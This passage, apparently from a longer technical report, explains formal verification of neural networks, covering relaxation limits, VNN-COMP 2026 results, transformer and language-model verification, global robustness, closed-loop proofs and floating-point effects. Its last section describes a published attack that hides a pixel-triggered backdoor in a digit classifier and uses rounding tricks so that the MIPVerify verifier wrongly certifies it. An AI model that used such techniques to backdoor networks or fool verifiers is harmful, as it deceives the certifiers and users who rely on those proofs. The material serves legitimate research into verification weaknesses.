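which is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every point the first part can really produce. Even the best layer-by-layer relaxation therefore can't prove that the output is at least 0.5, although this is true.

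A general theorem applies to any fixed convex relaxation that doesn't treat all of a network's layers at once. For any such relaxation and any error, however large, there is a ReLU network for which the bounds are off by more than that. The theorem concerns relaxations used alone, and a given network may not be affected. Splitting the problem into cases removes the limit. A strong multi-neuron relaxation can need exponentially fewer cases than a single-neuron one, but it takes much longer on each case, so it isn't obvious which is faster overall.

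### What "complete" means when time runs out

PyRAT's developers describe their tool as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time", but nobody can tell in advance how much time that is. At VNN-COMP, the time limits for one set of queries may total at most six hours, or an average of 3.6 minutes per query for a set of 100. Even with a one-hour limit, the exact solver in the table above left 28 percent of the images undecided. Completeness is still useful because extra time can help.

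A certifier who receives an inconclusive result should find out what caused it. If an incomplete verifier stopped because its bounds were too loose, running it again will give the same answer, and the applicant needs tighter bounds or splitting. After a timeout, a longer run or a faster computer may be enough. A crash provides no information about the network. An assessment report should distinguish these three cases.

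Partial results are also worth asking for. In the running example, the triangle failed to prove |y| ≤ 0.25 but proved |y| ≤ 0.5, which may be all the applicant needs if the rest of the system can tolerate an error of 0.5. A branch-and-bound run that stops early has usually proved the property on part of the input set. After the cut at x = 0.5, the verifier had proved the property on a quarter of the range. The applicant could report which parts have a proof, test the others more heavily, or keep the system from operating there.

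An inconclusive result is only weak evidence that the network is safe, even if an attack has also failed to find a counterexample, and it is not evidence that the network is unsafe. In experiments by Salman and colleagues, the best relaxation and the attack together left 45 percent of the images undecided for the classifier in the table. The exact solver then proved the classifier robust on some of these, at least 17 percent of all the images, and found almost no new counterexamples.

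A second digit classifier, with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and trained against attacks, did worse at ε = 0.1. The relaxation and the attack left 49 percent of the images undecided. The exact solver then proved the network robust on 29 percent of all images and left 16 percent undecided. For about 3 percent, or roughly one in eleven of the images it settled, it found counterexamples that the attack had missed. An applicant who counted every undecided image as a pass because the attack had failed would have wrongly passed these images.

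## How large are the networks that can be verified?

Whether a network can be verified depends less on its number of parameters (the weights and constants learned during training) than on how many inputs can vary and by how much, which operations the network contains, and how its developers trained it. In 2026, verifiers proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Yet the best-performing verifier in that year's main competition left more than a third of its queries undecided for two transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

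### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP groups its queries into benchmarks. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, the regular track in 2026 had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks, and the extended track had 245 queries. Two benchmarks exceeded the six-hour cap on the total of a benchmark's time limits, one of them at 15 hours.

Each team chose among rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a modest machine with one graphics processor and 24 GB of graphics memory. The time limit in the regular track averaged just over two minutes. The developer of a safety-critical product could afford far more computing.

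The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much as one with 1,080, and the number of solved queries is easier to interpret than the score:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved | Share of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79% |
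| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46% |

Vibecheck is a new tool, written largely by an AI coding assistant. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic verifier that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen built for comparison. It searches for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds with fixed and with adjusted slopes. If these aren't tight enough, it stops without an answer rather than splitting the problem into cases. SuperSimple found 85 percent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 percent as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods mainly help with proofs. Part of the gap may be due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

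Kaulen also meant SuperSimple to indicate what people without special expertise can achieve. Other teams may tune their tools to each benchmark, so a company that runs a verifier with its default settings on its own network shouldn't expect to solve 94 percent.

The overall rates also depend heavily on one benchmark, safeNLP, which supplies 1,080 of the queries and uses networks with only about 4,000 parameters. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN solved 91 percent of the queries and SuperSimple solved 32 percent. α,β-CROWN solved every query in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 queries it failed to solve, 190 came from five image-classifier benchmarks.

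In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, but solve rates from different years aren't comparable because the benchmarks change. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks from 2017 are a better guide to progress. Reluplex took about 110 hours on one property, with four timeouts. In 2026, PyRAT took under three seconds on the same property for each of the 45 networks, not counting start-up time. Some of that gain comes from better hardware.

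The largest networks have not grown at the same pace. The competition added VGG-16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, in 2022, and no network in the 2026 benchmarks was larger.

### Why a high solve rate does not give a size limit

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on eight benchmarks from the regular track. "Inputs" means the number of input values that can vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
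|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| YOLO | unclear | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Two-level lattice | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
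| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the sizes come from an overview table by Ladner and colleagues that contains errors. The table lists VGG-16, YOLO and the vision transformers in the extended track, but the statistics and results place them in the regular track. It also lists YOLO with at most 308 inputs and 37 million parameters, figures that seem to have been copied from a benchmark on database software. The YOLO network takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, so it has 3 × 52 × 52 = 8,112 inputs.

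Parameter count is a misleading guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest two-level lattice network has 67 million parameters, almost 900 times as many as the larger vision transformer, but many of its weights are zero and it has only two inputs. PyRAT settled every query in the two-level lattice benchmark within 20 seconds.

The benchmark uses the full-size version of VGG-16, a standard image classifier. About three quarters of its parameters are in one layer, which connects 25,088 values to 4,096 neurons and so has about 103 million weights (25,088 × 4,096). These weights take up memory, but the number of cases in branch and bound depends on the undecided neurons, and this layer can contribute at most 4,096 of them.

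The 18 queries about VGG-16 range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Each filter in the first layer covers 3 by 3 pixels, so one changed pixel can affect the layer's output at no more than 9 of its 50,176 positions. The effect spreads in later layers, but at many neurons the change is too small to make them undecided. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the properties in under 30 seconds each and took about 18 minutes for each of the other three, which are probably the ones that change the most pixels. Vibecheck was the only other tool to prove any of those three, and it proved one. The benchmark's description gives no perturbation radius, so it's hard to say how much robustness the 18 proofs establish.

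A benchmark with large networks can still be easy if it permits only tiny changes to the input. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a robot's camera moves or turns slightly. The networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 queries. But the example movements in the benchmark's description are 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees, far less than a moving robot's camera would shake.

The main obstacle to verifying the traffic sign networks, which are binarized, was their lack of robustness. The queries use perturbation radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 brightness steps. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 queries, and no tool proved robustness for any of the 45. The order of the results suggests that eight of the nine undecided queries are at the smallest radius. A better verifier might settle those nine, but the other 36 properties are false and could only hold for a better network.

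The people who propose benchmarks also select the queries, in ways that push the solve rate in both directions:

- The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and the tool developers vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track.
- For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the team removed images that basic linear bounds could already handle. SuperSimple's complete lack of proofs on both benchmarks is therefore no surprise, and a random sample of images would have been easier.
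- For the vision transformers, it also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample.
- For the lattice networks, the time limit determines how many networks fit into six hours.

An 80 percent solve rate on CIFAR-100 therefore does not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a random sample of the images a developer cares about.

### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers can also change the network to suit the verifier. In ordinary training, the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, measures the errors on the training images. In certified training, it also measures the errors that a verifier's bounds allow within a small box around each image. Six networks in the competition used a method called MTL-IBP, whose loss has roughly this form:

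loss = (1 − λ) × (loss on an attacked image) + λ × (loss on the worst scores that the interval bounds allow)

The worst scores combine the lower bound for the correct label with the upper bounds for the others, and λ sets how much they count. To reduce the second term, the network has to learn weights that keep the intervals narrow. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each with an interval 0.1 wide. With weights of 3 and −2, the interval for their weighted sum is 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 wide. With weights of 1 and −1, it is 0.2 wide, so it is less likely to include 0, which would leave the neuron undecided.

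Weights that keep the intervals narrow also limit what the network can learn, which lowers its accuracy. Kaulen checked all six networks with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images each, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object and TinyImageNet has 200. "Standard" is the share of images that the network labels correctly, and "certified" is the share for which the verifier also proved local robustness.

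| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard | Certified | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

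Good networks without certified training label well over 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At ε = 8/255, the certified networks mislabel more than two in five unaltered images. The loss of accuracy is smaller at 2/255 but still serious. Requiring proofs at 8/255 could push developers towards networks that make more mistakes on ordinary images, which would be a bad trade-off for most products.

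The two networks for ε = 2/255 show that the verifier can limit certified accuracy. The wide one labels more images correctly but has a lower certified accuracy and more than twice as many timeouts. If it were robust on every image that timed out, its certified accuracy would be 60.28 + 14.33 = 74.61 percent, against 72.62 percent for the other network. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier cannot prove it within 1,000 seconds per image.

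Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out. The timeouts alone took about 832 hours of computing, or nearly 35 days on one machine. The competition included 60 of the tasks, many of them hard, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

### Memory, cameras and aircraft

Graphics memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard implementations of interval and linear bounds need all the weights and relaxation coefficients on one graphics processor.

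A verifier's bounds can take up more memory than the network itself. When a verifier expresses each neuron's bound as a linear formula over the inputs, each formula needs one coefficient per input value. For a layer of 100,000 neurons and an image with 150,528 values, that is about 15 billion coefficients, or 60 GB at four bytes each, for the lower bounds alone. The processor that most teams used has 24 GB. Verifiers can save much of this space in convolutional layers, where each neuron depends on only a small part of the image. Vorobyov and Ilyushin instead spread the data over several processors, using two techniques devised for training large AI models. This allows larger networks but doesn't tighten the bounds.

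Size is no longer the main obstacle to verifying networks with a few physical inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks. Another example is a set of three networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. They have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, and seven tools solved all 62 queries about them.

Camera systems are much further out of reach. Carmakers rarely publish the size of their networks, but the YOLO benchmark gives some idea of the gap. To make verification simpler, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the main part of the object detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. The images are small as well. A full-HD colour image has 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 ≈ 6.2 million values, about 770 times as many as an image in the benchmark. The property to be proved is fairly weak. It requires only that at least one predicted box still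 locates the object with enough confidence, so the other boxes may be wrong and the detector may report objects that aren't there. α,β-CROWN proved this property in 66 of 72 cases.

Another Collins Aerospace benchmark, in the extended track, uses a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, an input size closer to a real camera's. Four tools found counterexamples for all six queries, so the results show that verifiers can load and attack such a network, but not that they can prove a property holds for it.

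### Transformers and language models

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses self-attention to combine information from all of them. The two in the competition are tiny. One has two layers and divides a 32-by-32-pixel image into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both label only about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team also replaced layer normalization, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. Even so, with ε set to a single brightness step, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries undecided after 100 seconds each.

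A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, at about one second each, and got full points. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark contains almost no false properties that could expose a faulty verifier, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the track, so the 123 proofs from α,β-CROWN are the safer figure.

Transformers are hard to verify partly because self-attention multiplies uncertain values by each other, whereas a ReLU network multiplies them only by fixed weights. For example, the tightest straight line above x² for x between 0 and 1 is y = x, which is too high by up to 0.25. Splitting the range in half reduces the largest error to 0.0625, and further splits shrink it but never eliminate it. A ReLU is exactly linear on each side of its kink, so one split there removes the error. Branch and bound can still prove a property of a transformer if there is a gap between the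 true outputs and the limit the property sets, but a finite number of splits is no longer guaranteed to settle every case.

*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, gives two kinds of linear bounds for these products, with parameters that the verifier can adjust, much as α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes for a ReLU.

Softmax, another part of self-attention, causes a different loss of precision. It turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If a verifier records only that two weights each lie between 0.3 and 0.7, its bounds allow both to be 0.7, for a total of 1.4. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) note in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that ordinary zonotopes can't represent softmax precisely. A richer version with constraints and on/off variables can, but existing tools need exponential time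 to extract bounds from it. The paper looks for a faster way to compute these bounds.

These errors build up from layer to layer. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of language models, concludes that for language tasks the resulting bounds are too loose to be useful, and that exact solvers are intractable for deep transformers. Randomized smoothing does scale to large transformers. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote among the labels the classifier gives them. But the guarantee is probabilistic and applies to the vote, not to the original network, and the developer has to retrain the classifier with noise.

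Language models are also far larger than anything in the competition. *StructZO* (2026), a paper on adapting such models to new tasks, uses models with 1.3 billion to 30 billion parameters. The smallest is about 17,000 times the size of the larger vision transformer. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a separate network with 128 hidden units classifies the embedding. The verifier analyses only the small network, which avoids the size problem, but a proof does not cover errors in the language model.

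Embeddings are also the usual way to define a neighbourhood for text. A verifier can allow each number in a word's embedding to change by a small amount, such as 0.01, which isn't possible with the word itself. These allowed changes form a box around the original embedding. Most points in the box don't correspond to any text, and a rephrased sentence may lie outside it. Generated text is harder still to verify, because the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feeds it back as input, so a property of a whole answer involves running the network many times. The first version of VNN-LIB couldn't express such a property, but version 2.0 can.

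Researchers have begun to work on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In 2026, the developers of NeuralSAT published a method called ZonoGPT, with the subtitle "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses sets that can represent products of uncertain values, and tightens the bounds with constraints such as softmax weights adding up to 1. It applies this to a very small language model, BERT-tiny, and to the smallest GPT-2. It aims to extend findings about a model's inner workings from one input to a small neighbourhood of embeddings, which is narrower than proving that the model behaves safely.

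*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the model, replacing one mechanism in a GPT-2-sized model with a short symbolic program and adjusting the rest so that it can't bypass the program. A solver then checks several properties of the resulting three-connection circuit, including robustness, over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this doesn't verify the original GPT-2. The prompts are also a tiny fraction of what users could type, since GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts.

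## What does a proof around one input say about other inputs?

Suppose a verifier has proved local robustness at ε = 8/255 around each of 1,000 test images. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The proofs apply to a new picture only if every one of its values is within 8/255 (eight brightness steps) of the corresponding value in a single test image. Photographs of two different cars will practically never be that close, and a passing cloud can change the light enough for two photographs of the same car to differ by more than that.

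For almost every new picture, then, the 1,000 proofs don't establish whether the network is robust. It may well be, and the proofs are some evidence of that, but this inference is statistical and needs its own assumptions.

### How much the boxes cover

Each box extends ε in both directions, so its sides are at most 16/255 long, or about 0.063. The share of the input space that it fills is at most

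(16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴

A thousand boxes fill at most 10⁻³⁶⁹¹ of the input space. Doubling ε would make each box about 10⁹²⁵ times larger, but each would still fill less than 10⁻²⁷⁶⁸ of the space. Faster verifiers couldn't check enough boxes to cover the space.

Volume is arguably a poor measure of coverage, because almost every point in this space looks like static that no camera will ever record. If the images that matter fill an equally tiny region, a modest number of boxes might cover a useful part of it. But a verifier would need a formal description of that region, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that such a description generally doesn't exist. A developer can at least estimate the coverage by collecting new images and counting how many fall inside a box. For ordinary photographs, the count would probably be close to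 zero.

With five physical inputs, the 3.2 million boxes from the section on aviation cover the whole range without gaps. At a tenth of a second per box, checking them all would take one computer about 89 hours. Branch and bound usually needs far fewer boxes.

### Why robustness can't hold everywhere

No useful classifier can satisfy a global version of local robustness, which would require that no change within ε alters the label of any possible input. If you gradually blend a picture labelled "cat" into one labelled "dog", the label has to switch at some point. The images just before and just after the switch differ by less than ε, so the property is false. With five inputs, every box that straddles the line between two advisories would fail for the same reason, even if the network were perfect.

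A change in the predicted class is a fault only if it happens away from the true boundary between classes. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) therefore distinguishes the true boundary from the network's own, but nobody can write down the true boundary between, for example, cats and dogs. Other definitions make an exception near the network's own boundary. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) relaxes the requirement there, while *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) gives the network an extra output for inputs that it can't certify. The definitions differ enough that *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) concludes that the field still needs to agree on a precise one.

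Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen make the exception depend on confidence, which they define as the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Their property is

if f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≥ δ for every other label j, then no allowed change to x alters the label c

Their tool, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest δ that makes this true for every possible image. It encodes two copies of the network, one for the image and one for its changed version, as a mixed-integer program. The networks have 20 to 2,077 neurons, and the solver runs for up to three hours.

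The result is useful only if real images reach the confidence δ. The table gives some results for two networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each figure is an average, expressed as a percentage of the highest confidence any input can produce.

| Neurons | Allowed change | Smallest δ | Most confident image in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | Every pixel, by up to 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% |
| 550 | Every pixel, by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
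| 2,077 | Every pixel, by up to 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
| 2,077 | Rotation by 10 degrees | 79% | 42% |
| 2,077 | A black 5 × 5 square near a corner | 2% | 42% |

Going by the averages in the first row, the guarantee starts well above the confidence of any digit in the dataset, so the theorem is correct for all possible images but covers none of the real ones. In the last row, it covers all but the least confident digits. Across all the experiments, the proved δ averaged 0.9 times the confidence of the most confident dataset image, so the guarantee often covers only the images the network is most confident about. One likely reason is that the property must also hold for static, and a network can be very confident about static.

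For networks that output quantities, a global property can instead limit how far the output moves:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ whenever x and x′ differ by at most ε

This avoids the problem at boundaries because scores change gradually, although an advisory can still flip when two scores are close. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested SABRE, a verifier for such properties. On the ACAS Xu networks, with input ranges from the original benchmark, SABRE and the older tool it builds on settled 109 of 230 problems, with seven minutes for each. For image networks, "global" covers only pairs of images that both lie within at most 12/256 of one chosen image, which is again a small box. Even so, the two tools settled only 33 of 158 problems on CIFAR-10, with time limits of up to two hours.

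The extra output in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* suggests checking each new picture when it arrives instead of relying on proofs about old ones. This requires bounds that take milliseconds to compute, and the system needs something safe to do when the check fails, which could happen often. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the section on size classifies 57.19 percent of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN proved it robust at 8/255 on only 35.49 percent. A system built on that network would have to withhold nearly four in ten of its correct answers.

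### Changes that a camera can produce

A property can describe a physical change with one or two parameters instead of letting every pixel vary independently. The MetaRoom benchmark from the section on size does this for a camera that moves along one axis or turns about another. According to Ladner and colleagues, its images come from a dense three-dimensional scan of a room, from which one can compute the view from any camera position. For each small movement, the benchmark records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes, and the verifier checks all images whose pixel values lie within these limits.

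The box contains every real view within the camera movement, so a proof for the box holds for all of them. It also contains images that no camera position produces, because it lets each pixel vary independently, while the pixels in a real view change together. α,β-CROWN produced 93 proofs and six counterexamples, and some of those counterexamples may therefore be impossible views.

The movements are about 10⁻⁵ m in either direction, so covering one metre of travel takes 50,000 boxes, which is feasible and far fewer than 10³⁶⁹⁴. Covering a full turn in steps of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees either way takes 720,000 intervals, so covering every combination of position and angle takes 36 billion boxes. A real camera can also move along two more axes and turn about two more. Allowing larger movements within each box would reduce the number of boxes, but each pixel's range widens as edges sweep across it,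 and the bounds soon become too loose. Even complete coverage would apply only to the room as scanned, with the same furniture and lighting.

### Generated images

A generative model can stand in for the camera. Developers train the model to turn a few numbers into a realistic image, and connect its output to the network they want to verify. The verifier treats the two as one network with only a few inputs, so it can cover the whole input range.

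One VNN-COMP benchmark models an aircraft taxiing along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The property requires the steering controller's output to stay close to a simple linear formula, which engineers can analyse more easily than the network. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, 59 of them with proofs.

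In a harder benchmark, one network generates pictures of a vehicle ahead at a chosen distance, with four more inputs for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and its estimate must stay close to the chosen distance. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters. Of the 21 queries, α,β-CROWN proved 8, found counterexamples to 12, and left one unsettled.

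These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce from the permitted inputs. To apply them to a real camera, a developer has to assume that the generator can produce every image the camera might record, or one close enough to it. A generator trained without images of wet tarmac may be unable to produce them, so the proof may not cover rainy conditions. A counterexample can also result from an error in the generator rather than in the second network. If the generator places the vehicle at the wrong distance, the property can fail even though the second network's output is correct for that image.

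The proof is exact for the images the generator can produce, but how well those images represent real ones remains uncertain. Developers can compare the two, but only on samples.

Even with a generator, a proof may cover only variations of a single image. In a third benchmark, a generator applies realistic shearing to an image of a handwritten digit, and each query covers a range of distortions of that image. Six tools settled all 72 queries.

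### Proofs over a whole state space

When the inputs are physical quantities, a proof can cover every state that a system may be in. The cersyve benchmark has control tasks with two to six such quantities and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. In each task, a network called a safety certificate marks some states as safe, and the verifier checks two properties over the entire bounded state space:

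- Every state marked as safe satisfies the safety constraint.
- From any such state, the controller's next action leads to another state marked as safe.

If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely, by induction. Three tools settled all 12 queries, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. Such a proof gives a stronger guarantee than any collection of local robustness proofs, but it depends on the equations of motion that the benchmark builds into the network. If the real vehicle is heavier than the equations assume, its next state may not be the one the verifier analysed.

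### Closed-loop proofs

Without a certificate, a tool can follow the system forward in time. It starts from a set of possible states and bounds the controller's outputs over that set. It uses these bounds to compute a set that contains every state the system can reach before the controller acts again, then repeats the process from the new set. Any overestimate in one round carries over into the next, so the sets can grow until they are useless.

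Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of an annual friendly competition for such tools. Four tools took part, with 12 benchmarks. Some of the results were:

| System | Starting states | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 79–100 m apart, each speed known to within 0.2 m/s | 5 s | All four tools proved a safe distance |
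| Quadrotor | Position and velocity within ±0.4 on each axis | 5 s | Two tools proved that it reaches its target height |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Cart within 0.1 m of the centre, pole within 0.1 radians of upright | 10 s | One tool succeeded, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 70–106 m away on each of two axes | 40 s | Neither tool that reported a result could prove the speed limit |

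The size of the starting set matters as much as the verdict. For the quadrotor, the tool JuliaReach succeeded only after each of the six ranges was shrunk to a hundredth of its width, which leaves 10⁻¹² of the original volume. The successful proof for the pole covers 40 percent of each of the four ranges, or about 2.6 percent of the volume. The spacecraft looked stable in simulations, but the sets that the tool CORA computed for it grew out of control.

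The controllers are also small, with at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. They receive quantities such as position and speed directly, so the results don't cover errors from a camera or from a separate network that estimates those quantities.

A closed-loop result also depends on how the model represents everything outside the network. Three tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into the required range in time, but a fourth, immrax, refuted the same property. The first three used the benchmark's specified interval of 0.05 seconds between controller updates, while immrax modeled the updates as continuous.

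A result can also depend on how people respond to a network. In the benchmark VerticalCAS, networks advise a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft, and the property should hold however the pilot follows the advice. The tools that attempted it simplified the problem by assuming one fixed rule for the pilot's choices. With an initial climb rate of −22.5, the aircraft stays out of the danger zone for ten seconds if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always picks the one that brings the two aircraft closer together. An engineer who saw only the first result would think the system safer than it is.

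### From proofs to probabilities

For cameras, the most practical way to go beyond the test images is to treat them as a random sample, as in the pedestrian example. For the CIFAR-10 network mentioned above, with proofs for 35.49 percent of 10,000 test images, the formula from the section on aviation gives a lower limit for new images from the same source:

0.3549 − √( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 10,000) ) ≈ 0.343

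With 95 percent confidence, then, the network has at least a 34.3 percent chance of labelling the next such image correctly and keeping that label under every change up to 8/255. The proofs cover every change only inside each box, and the claim about images outside the boxes is a statistical one about how often the network is robust around a random image.

The estimate has to include failed attempts, as in the pedestrian example. With this network, a developer would have to try about 2,800 images to get 1,000 proofs.

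The formula assumes that the images are drawn independently from the same source as those in service, which is hard to satisfy. CIFAR-10 photographs aren't a sample of what a car's camera records, so the 34.3 percent doesn't apply to the car. A thousand consecutive frames from the car itself wouldn't satisfy the assumption either, because at 30 frames per second they cover only 33 seconds of one drive.

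Showing that a failure rate is very low requires a very large sample. To show with 95 percent confidence that the network lacks robustness on fewer than one image in a million, a developer needs about three million independent images and a proof for each. At one second per proof, the proofs would take 35 days of computing, and collecting and labelling the images would probably take longer.

Samples can also miss the worst cases. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR with a search through 70,000 dataset images. In a test of the 550-neuron digit network with a black 9 × 9 square in the middle of the image, the search found label changes only at confidences up to 9 percent of the maximum. VHAGaR showed that label changes occur at up to 36 percent. Some of the extra failures may involve images that no camera would record, so the search may not have missed anything of practical importance.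 Neither method can determine whether it did without a formal description of realistic images.

ISO/IEC distinguish between demonstrating robustness, which can be done with statistics, and proving it, which takes formal analysis. The combined claim is a demonstration in this sense, even though it is built from proofs. It allows for exceptions without identifying them, so it can't show that a network meets a requirement covering every input in the domain. It can help show that the network meets a requirement that sets an acceptable failure rate, if the developer can show how the images were chosen.

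## Does the proof hold for the program that runs?

Most verifiers analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed program rounds its results. Rounding can make the program return a label that the proof rules out, even for an image the proof covers. The published evidence suggests that this rarely matters for networks that weren't built to deceive, but someone who controls the weights can exploit it.

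### How the order of additions changes the result

Computers often run networks in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 fits exactly. The next one, 16,777,217, does not, and the processor rounds it back to 16,777,216. As a result, the order of additions matters:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Each neuron adds up many products, and the file that describes the network doesn't specify the order of addition. A simple loop adds them from left to right. A faster program might keep two running totals, one for the terms in odd positions and one for those in even positions, and combine them at the end. For the terms 2²⁴, 1, −2²⁴ and 1, the loop gives 1 and the faster program gives the correct answer, 2. Graphics processors split the work across thousands of small units.

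The order can even change on a single machine. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the reissued report on EASA's project with Daedalean, explains that software libraries contain several programs for the same operation. Some libraries time these programs and pick the fastest for the given hardware and data layout. That layout includes the batch size, the number of images processed at once, so an image can get slightly different scores when processed alone than in a batch of 64.

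These differences are normally tiny. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a bound that holds for any order of addition. Apart from a negligible term for extremely small numbers, the error in a sum of n products is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. For a neuron connected to 784 pixels, the factor in front is about 0.005 percent. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many chips offer because it is faster, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the factor is 47 percent. Actual errors are usually far below these limits, but a proof has to allow for the worst case.

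### Rounding inside the verifier

A verifier also runs on a computer that rounds, so its bounds can be wrong even for the exact network. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited this in an early attack on MIPVerify, which encodes a network as a mixed-integer program. (MIPVerify did not enter VNN-COMP 2026.)

The attack network contains a neuron that adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴, so large that adding 1 to it leaves it unchanged even in 64-bit arithmetic. The program that runs the network adds the 1 last and correctly gets 1. The solver inside MIPVerify chooses its own order and can get 0. Later layers use this neuron as a switch, so when the solver gets 0, the verifier analyses a network in which the switch is always off.

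The researchers tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, checking whether any input in the whole permitted range got a different label from a chosen one. Such an input always existed, but all three solvers always reported that there was none.

Weights of 2⁵⁴ are easy to spot, so the researchers also spread each one over a chain of 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, the individual weights average about 2. This version still fooled the verifier in every test with ω above 2⁵⁴, and in more than 90% of tests with ω equal to 2⁵⁴.

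They then hid the switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the classifier's answer moves up by one digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every image of the dataset, so ordinary testing never triggers the switch. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can always turn it on, so none of the images is robust. But MIPVerify reported a failure rate of 4.38 percent, the same as for the original classifier.

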